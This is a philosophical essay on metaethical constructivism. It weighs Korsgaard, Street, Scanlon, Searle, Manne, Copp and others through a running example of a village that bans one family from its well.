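The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from Mark Timmons, that different constraints give different principles and a constructivist has no neutral way to choose between them. The village elders might design a procedure in which people know their ancestry and care above all about family honour, and it might well support the ban. Neither the elders nor Rawls can show that their procedure is the right one by pointing to its results. Adams (2001) argues that Scanlon's wording also assumes moral claims, because to say what someone can "reasonably" reject, Scanlon has to say which reasons are relevant and how much they support.

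Scanlon has a good answer to part of this. The family can object to the ban because they are thirsty, without claiming that it is wrong. In such cases the test derives a moral conclusion from reasons that are not themselves moral. The test still requires the villager to care about the thirst of people he despises, and Scanlon admits that the idea behind this requirement is "in a broad sense a moral view". It is a view about how we have reason to live with other people, and he does not claim to have constructed it. Shafer-Landau is therefore right that Scanlon relies on something prior to the construction, but this does not undermine his theory, which was only meant to explain right and wrong.

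Milo wants to explain moral truth itself. On his view, lying is wrong because rational people would choose norms that prohibit it if they chose impartially and had only the desires that nearly all human beings share. He admits that he designs the choice so that it condemns clear cases like rape and torture. His defence is that he uses these cases to identify what he is trying to explain, much as a chemist has to start with samples of water before she can find out what water is. He means the hypothetical choice to explain what the wrongness of these acts consists in, not to prove that they are wrong.

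This answers the charge of circularity, but it leaves a doubt about whether the choices of Milo's imagined choosers explain why anything is wrong. Milo says that if the choosers permitted something clearly wrong, we would have reason to change our description of them, and that we may not revise our judgments about the clear cases. A chemist would also revise a theory that did not fit her samples, but she has independent evidence of what the samples contain, while Milo has no evidence about his choosers beyond his own description of them. If we would replace the choosers for permitting torture, it is hard to believe that torture is wrong because of what they would choose.

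Walden (2015), in *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, looks for a position between the two options by describing a procedure that nobody could complete. Its inputs are judgements made from every perspective, and he argues that no collection of perspectives can be complete, because someone can always consider that collection as a whole from a perspective outside it. He compares this with set theory. If there were a set of all sets, we could use it to define the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would belong to itself if and only if it did not. Many philosophers conclude that there is no set of all sets. A village meeting held every year for ever would not be impossible to complete in Walden's sense, because we can think of even an infinite series of meetings as one finished whole. Walden argues that if the procedure can never be a finished whole, none of its verdicts makes the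 ban wrong, but the procedure does not detect a wrongness that was already there either.

This explains why people can always ask whether their latest agreement was right, but it explains less well why the answer should favour the family. The procedure also takes in the perspectives of villagers who hate the family. Walden allows it to discount some perspectives heavily, but that requires a standard for discounting. He thinks a procedure gets its legitimacy from the problem it is meant to solve, so the problem might supply the standard. But "How can everyone here share the water?" and "How can we keep our water from our enemies?" are different problems, and anyone who starts from the first has already taken the family's side.

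Others deny that the constraints have to be moral. Rees (2020), in *Habermasian Constructivism*, argues that Habermas escapes the dilemma because (D) and (U) are non-moral. Habermas tries to derive (U) from what people take for granted whenever they argue seriously, for instance that anyone with something relevant to say may speak. This has some force against a villager who comes to the meeting, argues with the family and then tries to silence them. It has much less force against a villager who never argues with them, because he has broken no rule of argument, though he may be behaving badly.

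Zhou (2015) argues in *Can Rawls' Constructivism Avoid the Euthyphro Dilemma?* that Rawls's version of constructivism is not open to Shafer-Landau's criticisms. That seems right about Rawls's later work, which openly starts from democratic ideals and makes no claim about what moral truth is. It is much less clear that it is right about his earlier view that there are no moral facts apart from the procedure.

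Shafer-Landau's dilemma shows that fair agreement cannot be the source of all moral truth, but it does not show that realism is true. A commitment to treating people as equals could exist before any hypothetical agreement and still depend on human beings. It might be something every reasoning agent already accepts, as Korsgaard believes, or something people acquired by living together. To rule this out, Shafer-Landau would need to show that whatever does not come from the agreement is also independent of everyone's attitudes, reasoning and practices.

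### Do fair conditions settle enough?

Even for people who accept the constraints, they may settle very little. Hegel made this complaint about Kant, who held that we should act only on principles we could will as laws for everyone. Hegel replied that theft contradicts such a law only if we have already decided that there should be property, and that a world without property is not contradictory. Some present-day Hegelians conclude that we need the norms of a particular community at a particular time to work out what to do.

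Suppose that in a dry summer, the families who dug the well say that those who did the work should draw water first. Families who arrived later, and have small children, say that those in greatest need should draw first. Neither side is asking for special treatment, since each would accept its own principle even if it favoured other families. Everyone could follow either principle, so O'Neill's requirement does not decide between them.

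The other procedures give an answer only when we add more facts. A chooser behind the veil knows that she might turn out to be a thirsty newcomer, or that she might live in a village where nobody digs the next well because digging earns nothing. Which is worse depends on how dry the summer is and how soon the village will need another well. Scanlon's comparison of objections clearly favours the newcomers if their children may die. If everyone has enough to drink and the quarrel is only over water for vegetables, it is hard to say whose objection is stronger.

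Constructivists concede much of this. Milo thinks there may be no truth about exactly how much we must sacrifice to save someone's life, and that his imagined choosers might leave such matters to each society's conventions. Scanlon allows that some claims about reasons may be neither true nor false, in which case some moral claims could be too. But the procedures still settle some questions. Milo argues that his choosers would let people break a promise to prevent a serious injury, but not whenever breaking it would do slightly more good, because promises would then be useless. Rawls's and Scanlon's procedures also rule out the ban, for quite different reasons. The objection is strongest against anyone who hoped to derive a complete morality from fair conditions alone.

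Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices fills part of the gap. It applies when we need some practice to avoid a result that each of us has strong reason not to want. If people widely accept such a practice, and it is neither unfair nor needlessly burdensome, then it is wrong not to comply with it, even if a different practice would have worked just as well. His example is privacy. Everyone has reason to want some, but societies can draw the line in different places, and once a society has drawn it reasonably, crossing it is wrong.

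The queue at the well fits this principle. The villagers need some way of taking turns, and queuing is the one they have, even though nobody could deduce from fair conditions that they should queue rather than draw lots. The ban does not fit, because it is unfair and prevents nothing that everyone, including the family, has strong reason to want to avoid. Scanlon can therefore explain why most outsiders accept the queue and reject the ban, although the villagers enforce both in the same way.

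### Watching people who have not agreed

On all these views except O'Neill's, which does not depend on agreement, a rule's moral standing depends on what people would accept in conditions that seldom or never hold. A traveller on the bench by the well sees what the villagers accept in their actual conditions. If the banned family never complain, she cannot infer that they have no reasonable objection, because they may be afraid. The other villagers' approval is no better as evidence, because they all know which family they belong to when they consider the ban.

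She can still gather relevant evidence. Suikkanen points out that we can learn what different principles lead to by observing communities that have adopted them. The traveller can measure the walk to the river and notice whether the family's children are often ill. She can visit a village with no such ban to see whether anything goes wrong there, and ask whether people fought at the well before they began to queue. If she speaks to the family in private, she may hear an objection that nobody has voiced in public.

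From these observations she learns how heavy the burdens are and who carries them. She still has to compare the burdens and decide whether the others could reasonably set aside the family's objection. The villagers may never have made that comparison, so she can't learn to make it by copying what they do.

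## Does being a reasoning agent commit anyone to particular values?

A villager who despises the banned family may never have agreed to treat them as equals, and he can reject any procedure based on the assumption that he should. Korsgaard thinks he is still committed to treating them as equals because he acts for reasons, and in her view nobody can do that without valuing humanity in themselves and in others. Street thinks acting for reasons commits him to almost no particular values.

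Korsgaard and Street both hold that truths about reasons follow from the practical standpoint. They disagree about how much follows from valuing as such, regardless of what a person values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using Street's terms, calls Korsgaard a "Kantian" constructivist and Street a "Humean" one.

### Korsgaard's regress

A thirsty dog simply goes to the water. A thirsty villager can notice that she wants to push to the front and ask whether wanting to is any reason to do it. Once she has asked, the desire cannot settle the matter by itself. Nor can a second desire, because she can ask the same question about that one. In an argument she published in 1996, Korsgaard looks for something that could bring the questions to an end:

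1. People can reflect on their desires, and someone who is reflecting cannot act on a desire until she takes it to be a reason.
2. To decide whether it is a reason, she needs a principle that she accepts as her own.
3. Her principles come from her practical identities, the descriptions under which she values herself and finds her life worth living, such as mother, friend or member of this village.
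4. She can also ask why it matters whether she lives up to these identities. Being a villager does not answer that, since she could leave and stop thinking of herself as one.
5. It matters because she must have some practical identity. Without one she would have no reasons and could not act. She has this need because she is human, which here means a reflective animal that acts for reasons.
6. So if any of her identities gives her reasons, she must value her own humanity for its own sake.
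7. If she values her own humanity, she must also value everyone else's.

Korsgaard means her argument to apply even to people whose way of life seems to permit cruelty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a Mafioso who keeps strictly to a code of loyalty still fails as a rational agent, because he cannot justify his actions by principles that hold for everyone.

She points out that Kant's demand for principles we could will as laws doesn't settle whom those laws cover. They could cover only a person's own interests over a lifetime, as an egoist's law does, or only the members of a clan. A villager who lives by "we look after our own" has a law and an identity to go with it, so nothing in steps 1 to 3 counts against him. Only the later steps could require him to care about the banned family.

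Korsgaard does not claim that the argument, if it works, shows exactly which obligations we have, or that moral obligations always outweigh others. A villager who came to value the family's humanity might still face a real conflict between that value and a promise to his father to keep them out. Step 6 is also conditional, so it does not refute someone who concludes that nothing gives him any reasons. Korsgaard would say that he could not live by that conclusion, because a reflective person who took nothing to be a reason could not act.

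### Must the source of value be valuable?

Step 6 seems to depend on the principle that whatever makes other things valuable must be valuable itself. Several critics deny this. Thirst makes a drink valuable to the villager, but it doesn't follow that thirst is worth having. Humanity could likewise make everything else valuable without being valuable itself.

In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) argues from what it is to value a person instead of relying on the general principle. People who value poetry read it, write it or make sure that good poems survive. We value people differently, by treating their interests and choices as worth promoting, or at least by not interfering with them. If the villager treats what is important to her as worth pursuing just because it is important to her, she already values herself in the way we value people.

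This is a better argument, but it depends heavily on the words "just because". If asked why she fetches water for her child, the villager will say that the child needs it, and she may well think that this would matter even if she stopped caring. Korsgaard would answer that something has to explain why the child's needs matter, and that if there are no independent values, the explanation must lead back to the people who value things. A Humean could agree that there are no independent values but end the explanation with the fact that the villager values her child and that her other values support this. It isn't obvious that she must also value herself as the source of that value.

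In 1986 Korsgaard was inclined to think the argument showed that humanity has something like intrinsic value. She later decided that all value comes from valuing, so she concluded instead that nobody can value anything without valuing themselves. This partly answers critics who suspected her of relying on a realist premise about the worth of humanity. But the new conclusion is also more modest. Valuing yourself, in this sense, may amount to little more than taking your own aims seriously, which even very selfish people do.

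### Why should my humanity commit me to yours?

Korsgaard admits that consistency alone does not justify the move from step 6 to step 7. Consistency requires the villager to grant that the family's needs give them reasons, just as his needs give him reasons, but it does not require him to act on theirs. Similarly, a chess player can see that her opponent has a good reason to take her queen without having any reason to help.

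Her original answer draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no private language. If a word stood for something that only its user could identify, nothing would count as using it wrongly, and so it would not mean anything. Korsgaard thinks that reasons, like meanings, cannot be private. When a mother from the banned family calls the villager by name, he understands her and so can't hear her words as mere noise. He can walk on only by ignoring her. She might ask how he would like it if someone kept his children from the water. He will find that he would resent it as well as dislike it, and would think the other person was obliged to stop. In thinking so, he assumes that being a person is enough to give someone a claim on others, and since she is a person, she has a claim on him too.

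Korsgaard's argument describes well how people are sometimes brought to change their minds, but it is less convincing as a proof. By her own account, Wittgenstein's argument rules out only meanings that nobody else could understand. The villager's reasons for keeping the family away are easy to understand. The family understands his reasons without sharing them, and he can understand theirs in the same way. His resentment might also rest on the thought that his own children are special. Korsgaard replies that if he listens to the question at all, he has already admitted that he and the mother are each "someone". But he could admit that and still think that some people matter less than others.

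In 2021 Korsgaard gives a different answer. She distinguishes a valuable property from a normative standing, which is a status that gives its holder certain rights or powers. A man who prizes his intelligence might take care of it without caring about anyone else's. But if he says that he may vote because he is a citizen, it makes no sense for him to deny that his neighbour's citizenship gives her the same right. Korsgaard thinks humanity is like citizenship. When we treat our ends as good because we have chosen them, we claim a power to make things worth pursuing, and we base that claim on something every human being has.

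The comparison works well against a villager who says, "I'm a human being and I need water," and expects the others to make room for him, because he can't then deny that the family's being human counts too. It works less well against one who claims his place as a descendant of the village's founders, because the family can't claim that. It doesn't work against a villager who takes the water without claiming any right to it. Citizens share the right to vote because a constitution gives it to all of them. Kant's equivalent is a community of all rational beings who make moral laws together, but the dispute is about whether the villager has to think of himself as a member of that community.

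### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard also tells people who ask why they should accept these principles that following them is part of what it is to act. This is constitutivism, the attempt to derive norms from what it is to be an agent or to act. A house is for shelter, so one that lets in the rain is a bad house, and we don't need a separate rule that houses should be dry. Similarly, on Korsgaard's account, agents are effective, which requires the villager to take the means to her ends, and autonomous, which requires her to act on principles she could will as laws for everyone.

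In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) explains the appeal of this strategy. We can ask why we should follow any ordinary norm, and the answer will usually cite another norm, about which we can ask the same question. If being subject to a certain norm is part of being an agent, it seems the questions can stop there.

One worry is that nobody could ever break such a norm. If the villager drives a thirsty child away from the well, he seems either to have complied with the norm or not to have acted at all. Korsgaard replies that acting requires only trying to follow the principles, and people can try badly. This leaves room for bad actions, though it is strange to describe a man who calmly drives a child away from water as trying to act on a law for everyone.

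In his 2006 objection, Enoch grants the constitutivist's account of agency. He imagines someone content to be a "shmagent", "a nonagent who is very similar to agents" but lacks whatever is supposed to make agents subject to the norm. This person asks why he should care about being an agent. Enoch compares agency with chess. Someone is playing chess only if they are trying to checkmate their opponent, and this aim makes some moves correct. But if the building is about to collapse, the fact that advancing your rook is the correct move gives you no reason to stay and advance it. The rules of chess matter only to someone with a reason to play. If agency is similar, its norms matter only to someone with a reason to be an agent, and constitutivists cannot get that reason from the norms themselves.

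Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency is not like chess. Playing chess is one way of exercising agency, and so is deciding to stop. We can consider whether chess is worth playing without playing it, but we can't consider whether agency is worthwhile without exercising it, because only agents ask for reasons and weigh them. Ferrero accepts that people can stop being agents, as they do when they fall asleep or kill themselves, but a person who is deciding whether to live is still weighing reasons. A shmagent who argues with us is therefore already doing what agents do, and one who doesn't argue hasn't challenged anything.

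Enoch answered in 2011 that even if we can't avoid being agents, it doesn't follow that the norms of agency give us reasons. Silverstein illustrates the point with someone who is falling and cannot stop. It would be odd to ask whether he should be falling, but his having no alternative doesn't show that falling is worthwhile. Enoch adds that the shmagent only illustrates a doubt about whether the features that make us agents have any authority. That doubt remains even if nobody can consistently play the part of the shmagent, so Ferrero's reply seems incomplete.

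Silverstein defends constitutivism differently. He thinks that agency is all too easy to escape, and that Enoch's challenge conflates two questions. The first is whether an agent should remain an agent, which people ask when they consider taking a nap or throwing themselves on a grenade to save their comrades. That question makes sense, and the norms of agency determine the answer, even if the answer is to stop being an agent. The second is whether a being that is not an agent has a reason to become one. That question doesn't make sense, because only beings that can act for reasons have reasons to act. We could say that rocks perform "ractions", but that would not show that rocks have difficult decisions to make. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* similarly concludes that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

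These replies show that Enoch has not ruled out constitutivism in general. But Silverstein's defence is most convincing if agency requires only something fairly modest, such as the ability to act on reasoning. Beings that lack this ability are like squirrels, and it is easy to accept that squirrels have no reasons. If agency also requires valuing everyone's humanity, the beings that fall short of it might include a villager who makes plans, argues about them, keeps his promises to his friends and sees no reason to care about the banned family. Korsgaard has to show that he is committed to valuing the family whether he realizes it or not. Her argument for that depends on steps 6 and 7, so she can't use constitutivism to defend those steps.

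### Street's alternative

Street thinks that all such attempts to derive morality from agency fail. She also rejects realism, because of her Darwinian dilemma, so she derives a person's reasons from the values that person happens to have, together with the non-normative facts (those that do not concern what is good or what anyone ought to do). On her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for a person to act if the judgement that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" the person's other judgements about reasons.

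A villager's judgement can fail this test because of the facts or because of his other values. Suppose he thinks the family should stay away from the well because their grandfather poisoned it, then learns that nobody poisoned it and the water went bad after a flood. His judgement was mistaken because it depended on a false belief. He might then say that the family should stay away because the grandfather started the feud, which is true. But he also thinks it would be outrageous for anyone to punish his own daughter for something he did before she was born, and he can't point to any difference between the cases that he himself would count as relevant. If he keeps his view about his daughter, his judgement about the family fails the test, and it was wrong even before he noticed the conflict.

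He could also make his views consistent by deciding that guilt does pass from parents to children, and that his daughter would deserve her punishment. Street's theory favours the kinder revision only if his other values do. Most people's other values probably would, because most people care about many things that count against cruelty, but the theory does not guarantee this for everyone.

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a further difficulty, which arises when a person's judgements conflict. The villager might be equally sure that he must keep his promise to his dying father to uphold the ban, and that he must not let a child go thirsty. If each judgement fails when he considers it from the standpoint of the other, he seems to have no reason to do either. That is hard to believe, since he is torn because there seem to be reasons on both sides. Street could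 say that his remaining values will usually support one judgement over the other, but he most needs an answer when they don't.

### The ideally coherent Caligula

The hardest case for Street is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's imaginary version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula values making other people suffer above everything else. He knows all the relevant facts and never reasons badly. He has no sympathy, and no wish for friendship or a good name that might conflict with his main aim.

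The torturer's judgement that he has a reason to torture a prisoner passes Street's test. He has the facts right, including exactly how much it will hurt. He hasn't overlooked a better means to his end, and none of his other values conflicts with the torture. Street accepts that he has a reason to torture the prisoner, and that he may have no reason at all not to.

She can accept this without approving of him. On her view, our reasons depend on our values, just as his depend on his, and our values give us excellent reasons to stop him. She also denies that our commitment to morality should weaken when we learn that it is contingent. Love is contingent too, since a man might easily never have met his wife, but knowing this doesn't make him love her less. Michael Bratman objects that love's power to move us is different from its authority. Caligula's love of cruelty may be as powerful as our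 sympathy, so the comparison with love doesn't help show that our values have authority as well as power.

Many philosophers consider this verdict on Caligula a serious problem for Street's view. Her defenders can point out that nobody like him has ever existed. Real tyrants usually want admiration or love someone, and these other values may give them reasons to stop, even if they never notice. But these seem to be the wrong kind of reason. The obvious reason for Caligula to stop is what he is doing to the prisoner, and a theory that bases his reason to stop on his other interests leaves this out.

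Street's critics also need to explain in what sense Caligula has a reason to stop if he could never discover it by thinking about anything he cares about. Korsgaard thinks he could discover it, because anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, but that depends on the doubtful steps in her argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Engstrom allows that a coherent Caligula is conceivable, but thinks that general facts about moral feeling and about how much people depend on one another rule him out. Maclure looks outside Caligula's own standpoint, to the norms that the people around him have established and will blame him for violating.

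In 2016 Street herself suggested a way to make ethics more objective. If every agent faces the same problem and morality is the best solution, everyone has a reason to be moral, without any need for independent moral facts. She takes the problem to be that we become attached to things and then lose them. Drawing on Buddhist thought, she proposes that we identify with awareness itself, which belongs to no particular person and can't be lost, and she connects this with an ethics of compassion. Caligula can lose things too, so he has the problem, but it is less clear that he has to accept this solution. Most people would choose to keep loving their children and risk the grief, and he might make the same choice about hurting his victims. It's also hard to see how anyone could make everyday choices from such an impersonal point of view.

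### Can Humeans rule Caligula out?

Other Humean constructivists have tried to avoid Street's conclusion without accepting Korsgaard's argument. Lenman thinks that to deliberate at all, a person has to fit her present commitments together with her past and future ones, and has to do this among other people who are doing the same. This shared deliberation rules out torture for fun. On Lenman's view, Caligula need not have reasoned badly. His case is more like a political breakdown, because he has put himself outside any community that could deliberate together.

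Julia Driver (2017) starts from the fact that human beings are social. Creatures who feel sympathy and have to live together are under pressure to judge by general rules rather than only from their own point of view. A villager who hears his neighbours condemn the ban can realise that his own feelings were partial, and correct them. Driver hopes this explains why moral judgements tend to be general, without claiming that reason itself requires them to be.

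Dale Dorsey (2018) draws on Hume's account of taste. Just as good critics tend to agree about which works are beautiful, people whose sentiments are "in a sound state" should tend to agree about value, and their agreement is evidence of what our shared human nature approves. Dorsey thinks immoralists are socially dysfunctional and defeat themselves, because they undermine our understanding of ourselves as creatures who contribute to a society. He doesn't think they are incoherent.

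The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that any of these proposals improves much on Street's, because each depends on something its author has not constructed. Lenman's procedure already includes ideals of freedom and equality. Driver relies on a vague account of human nature, and has to explain why feeling sympathy should oblige anyone to act on it. Dorsey has to say which sentiments are sound without assuming the values he is trying to explain. He must also assume that sound people will agree, and for the right reasons. Nearly everyone in the village agrees about the ban, but that might be because of an old feud or fear of disagreeing with the neighbours.

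This criticism affects them differently. Lenman does not claim to construct everything. He openly argues for equality as a moral ideal, and uses expressivism to explain what he is doing when he argues for it. Driver and Dorsey can say that facts about human nature are ordinary facts, which Street allows everyone to use. But these facts alone don't give Caligula a reason to stop. If he has some of the sympathy that other people have, then he isn't the Caligula of the example, and Street can agree that he has a reason to stop. If he has no such sympathy, we still need to know why a fact about what other people are like should give him a reason.

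### The judgement of the wise

Mark LeBar's Aristotelian constructivism begins its account of practical reason with the good life for a human being and the practical wisdom needed to live it. Korsgaard and Street instead ask what follows from a formal description of agency or valuing, one that does not say in advance what is worth caring about. On LeBar's view, no fact about what a good life is exists apart from the judgement of people with practical wisdom. He still counts himself a modest realist, since he holds that true judgements represent something real, though something that depends on our exercising judgement well.

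This lets him say that Caligula is wrong without having to find a contradiction in his values. People become wise partly by training their feelings as well as their reasoning, through upbringing and habit, until they feel pleasure and pain at the right things. Caligula lacks this training, so his values do not set the standard, even for him, however coherent they are.

LeBar's view also has an advantage in disputes that principles don't settle. In the dry summer, the families who dug the well and the newcomers with small children can each appeal to a principle. A wise villager doesn't have to choose one principle to apply every year. She can consider how low the water is, how old the children are and whether anyone will dig again next spring, and judge that the children should drink first this week.

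It is harder to say what makes her wise. If we call her wise because she judges correctly, there must already be correct answers for her to get right, and LeBar denies that these exist apart from wise judgement. If we call her wise for some other reason, such as her age or her neighbours' respect, her judgement might be terrible. LeBar thinks we gradually work out what a good life is and what wisdom is by using each idea to improve the other. People may well learn about both this way, but two ideas can support each other and both be wrong. The village elders are calm and experienced, and feel exactly what their upbringing taught them to feel. They think the ban is part of living well there, and everyone who might call them wise grew up in the same village.

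## How could a social practice give anyone a reason to act?

The village elders learned their standards of good judgement in the village, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use their wisdom to test the village's practices. Some constructivists think this learning shows where reasons come from. They hold the practice-based view, also called intersubjectivism, that some reasons arise from the social practices people take part in. For example, a latecomer to the village well has a reason to wait because people there draw water in the order they arrive.

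Nobody disputes that a social practice can, in one sense, give someone a reason to act. If the villagers will scold her for pushing in, she has a reason to wait, just as she has a reason to wear a hat in strong sun. The practice-based view is the stronger claim that the practice can make it true that she ought to wait, much as it makes it true that it is someone else's turn.

### Rules that create what they govern

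Rawls described two ways of thinking about a rule in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), twenty-five years before his lectures on constructivism. On the "summary" conception, a rule is a summary of how past cases were decided. For example, someone who has several times judged it best not to tell dying people what is wrong with them might adopt this as a rule of thumb. People would fall ill and ask what is wrong with them even without the rule, and anyone may set it aside when a case looks unusual.

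On the "practice" conception, the rules come before the actions they define. Rawls uses "practice" for any activity structured by rules that define roles, moves, penalties and defences, such as a game, a trial or a parliament. You can throw a ball, run or swing a piece of wood anywhere, but you can steal a base only in a game of baseball. If a batter asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole, just this once, we assume he is joking.

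The villagers talk about turns. Although anyone can stand behind a man at a well, people can take their turn, hold a place for a neighbour or jump the queue only if there is a queue. If the villagers instead treated the queue as a rule of thumb, because letting the earliest arrival go first usually prevents a scuffle, a woman who could fill her bucket while the man ahead was still unloading his donkey would only have to decide whether this was one of the usual cases.

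Rawls wanted to defend utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most good overall. Critics said that a utilitarian would have to break a promise whenever doing so was even slightly better overall. Rawls answered that justifying a practice is different from justifying an act within it. If a boy asks why a certain man went to jail, his father can say that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail at all, the father has to talk about protecting the public. Similarly, promising is useful partly because people who make a promise give up the right to break it merely because breaking it would do more good. They can still offer the excuses that the practice allows, such as that keeping the promise would have been disastrous.

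So a villager who is asked why she is waiting need only say that it isn't her turn. If someone asks why the village takes turns, she has to say that it prevents fights and spilled water, and she is then speaking as someone who might change the queue rather than as someone standing in it.

Rawls shows how a rule can settle what a participant in a practice should do, but not that the practice is the ultimate source of her reason to do it. He thinks a practice deserves support when it serves people's interests, a standard that doesn't come from the practice itself. Rules also may not give outsiders a reason to act. A man who walks across a baseball field has no reason to run around the bases, because he isn't playing. The traveller who comes to the well for water might likewise say that she isn't taking part in the practice, so its rules give her no reason to follow them.

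### What makes it someone's turn

The American philosopher John Searle tries to explain how practices give people rights and duties. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) starts from the fact that money depends on people accepting it. Even so, it is objectively true that a certain piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill.

Searle thinks that rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C" create such facts. For example, being the earliest arrival still waiting (X) counts as having the next turn (Y) at the well (C). He calls these rules constitutive. He calls a rule such as "drive on the right" regulative, because it governs driving, which people could do without the rule.

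A person who has the next turn has what Searle calls deontic powers, which include rights, duties and permissions. Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, defends the importance of these powers against Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala, who try to reduce constitutive rules to regulative ones. They describe two people who each follow a strategy of using a piece of land if they occupied it first and leaving it alone if the other did. Searle objects that this doesn't yet give either person a right to the land. If the villagers merely followed a similar strategy at the well, a man who found someone drawing water ahead of him might be surprised, but he would have no grounds for complaint.

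Searle also holds that deontic powers give people reasons that don't depend on what they want. Leaving the law aside, your only reason to drive on the right is that everyone else does, but you would be obliged to keep a promise even if most people broke most of theirs. When you want a beer, your desire is your reason to drink one. When you have promised to help a neighbour, the promise gives you a reason to help, and recognizing that reason may make you want to, although Searle admits that it often doesn't.

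This is a good account of what it is to have a turn, but a weaker account of why anyone must respect one. Being born into a certain family can also count as being barred from this well, and the villagers then believe they have a duty to keep that family away. Searle writes that people act on obligations by recognising the "validity" of a reason. By accepting a rule, the villagers show that they treat the reason as valid, but we still need to know when they are right.

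### Reasons that nobody chose

The philosopher Kate Manne named the practice-based view in her essay *On Being Social in Metaethics* (2013). In a passage that Maclure quotes, she says that reasons of a certain type "arise directly from facts about what we do" when we take part in shared activities or have particular relationships with one another. These practices usually result from long negotiation and collaboration, and so are "entirely man-made, but not by any one man or woman".

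This describes the queue well. A woman born in the village never voted for it. It may have grown out of her great-grandparents' quarrels without any of them designing it, and she can't cancel it by deciding not to care.

When a father tells a child who has just jumped a queue that "one doesn't do that here", he is correcting the child. If he were only describing how people behave, the child would have just proved him wrong. Practices of this kind already include standards, so Manne is not trying to derive a reason from a mere regularity, such as most villagers carrying their buckets in the left hand.

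The word "directly" makes the view controversial. Someone could agree that the queue affects what we should do, but only because pushing in causes fights or disappoints people. On a practice-based view, the queue can give us a reason without these effects. Friendship is perhaps the best case. If you ask a man why he is spending his Saturday carrying someone's furniture, "he's my friend" seems a complete answer, and it would be odd for him to add a general principle in favour of helping friends. A similar answer is less obviously complete for strangers at a well. Manne's definition covers only some reasons, so she could hold that practices give reasons directly in some cases without claiming that all value comes from them.

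### Authority that people give one another

Philosophers influenced by Hegel go further and argue that there would be no authority or obligation without social practices. Robert Brandom, whom Maclure also quotes, holds that authority, responsibility and commitment did not exist until human beings started treating one another as authoritative, responsible and committed. He contrasts this with an older view that people could learn how they ought to behave from features of the world that are independent of their attitudes. Robert Pippin reads Hegel as claiming that people in a sense invented moral norms. Terry Pinkard reads Hegel as describing how a community comes to count new things as good reasons when its old way of life fails by its own standards.

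The key idea is that people gain authority and responsibility together by recognising one another, which means treating one another as able to make claims and answer for them. Suppose a villager asks her neighbour to hold her place in line while she fetches a second bucket. If he agrees, she can hold him responsible for it, and he can tell the next person that the place is taken. He could not have given himself this authority by announcing it, because she has to entrust the place to him and the others have to accept his word. They will also blame him if he lets his cousin in instead.

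Korsgaard thinks reasons get their authority from a person's own reflection. Hegelians think people can reflect and commit themselves only because others recognise them as able to. For example, a child becomes someone who can make promises by growing up among people who hold her to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hegelians also think that people acquire autonomy within institutions, and that the reasons with authority differ from one society to another.

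The encyclopedia describes two worries about purely social versions of this view. One is relativism, since reasons that depend on a particular society may be of little use in criticising it. The other is reification, which here means treating something people have made as if it were fixed and beyond question. Some Hegelians reply that human beings are social by nature, so their relations with one another are part of what they are and not just a convention. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that norms are arbitrary inventions, but it doesn't explain which social relations create real obligations, since even a feud is a social relation.

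### What it would be rational for the village to choose

David Copp answers that the correct moral code for a society is the one it would be rational for that society to choose, given its needs, values and circumstances. A society has to get its members to accept some moral code if they are to keep cooperating. Copp's theory resembles Rawls's in making moral truth depend on a choice, but in Copp's theory the particular society's needs and values determine that choice.

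The villagers need to get water without fighting, so it would be rational for them to choose some way of taking turns. Queuing and drawing lots might work equally well if they were starting afresh, but they already have a queue that everyone understands, and changing it would cause some confusion and a few arguments. That may be enough to make queuing part of the correct code. If so, a latecomer ought to wait even if she cares nothing for the village, since on Copp's view moral obligations bind people regardless of what motivates them.

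Copp can therefore distinguish the code a society has from the code it ought to have, which is hard to do if accepting a norm is enough to make it binding. But he gives up part of what makes the practice-based view distinctive, because on his theory the queue matters only as one of the facts that make a certain code rational. It is also unclear why the code that would be rational for a village should determine what one villager ought to do. She may agree that the village is better off with a queue but see that she would be better off pushing in. Copp can say that morality is simply the code that solves the village's problem, but she can still ask, as Korsgaard would, why she should follow it.

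### Maclure's missing history

Maclure calls his view contextual constructivism and presents it as an improved version of Street's. He agrees with her that we have to start from the values people already have, since nobody can judge from a point of view outside all valuing. He also accepts her evolutionary explanation of how people came to value things at all. And he agrees that we should test a judgement by how well it fits our other judgements, though he thinks Street leaves this method vague.

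Maclure's example is assisted dying. Competent patients have a firmly established right to refuse treatment, even if it would save their lives. Doctors are allowed to put terminally ill patients into a continuous coma to relieve their pain. We also think that people should decide for themselves what makes a life good. Someone who accepts all this will find it hard to explain why a competent patient with a serious and incurable disease should not be allowed to ask for help to die. Maclure concludes that assisted dying should be legal, without appealing to moral facts that are independent of people. He admits that the method is fallible, that it sometimes supports more than one answer, and that a set of abhorrent beliefs could be perfectly coherent.

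Maclure sees a historical gap in Street's theory. Evolution may explain why parents care for their children and why small groups punish cheats. Street describes the standpoint of a person today in purely formal terms, as whatever that person values. But she says almost nothing about how people got from caring for their children and punishing cheats to a principle such as the equal dignity of all human beings.

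The search for coherence cannot fill the gap either. Maclure doubts that the general principles just sum up many particular judgements, such as that slavery and religious persecution are wrong. Mary Wollstonecraft used existing ideals from Enlightenment philosophy to show that the treatment of women was unjust, and Martin Luther King used existing ideals from American public culture to show that the treatment of African Americans was unjust. These examples show that reformers use general principles, though earlier reformers may still have formed those principles by generalising from particular cases.

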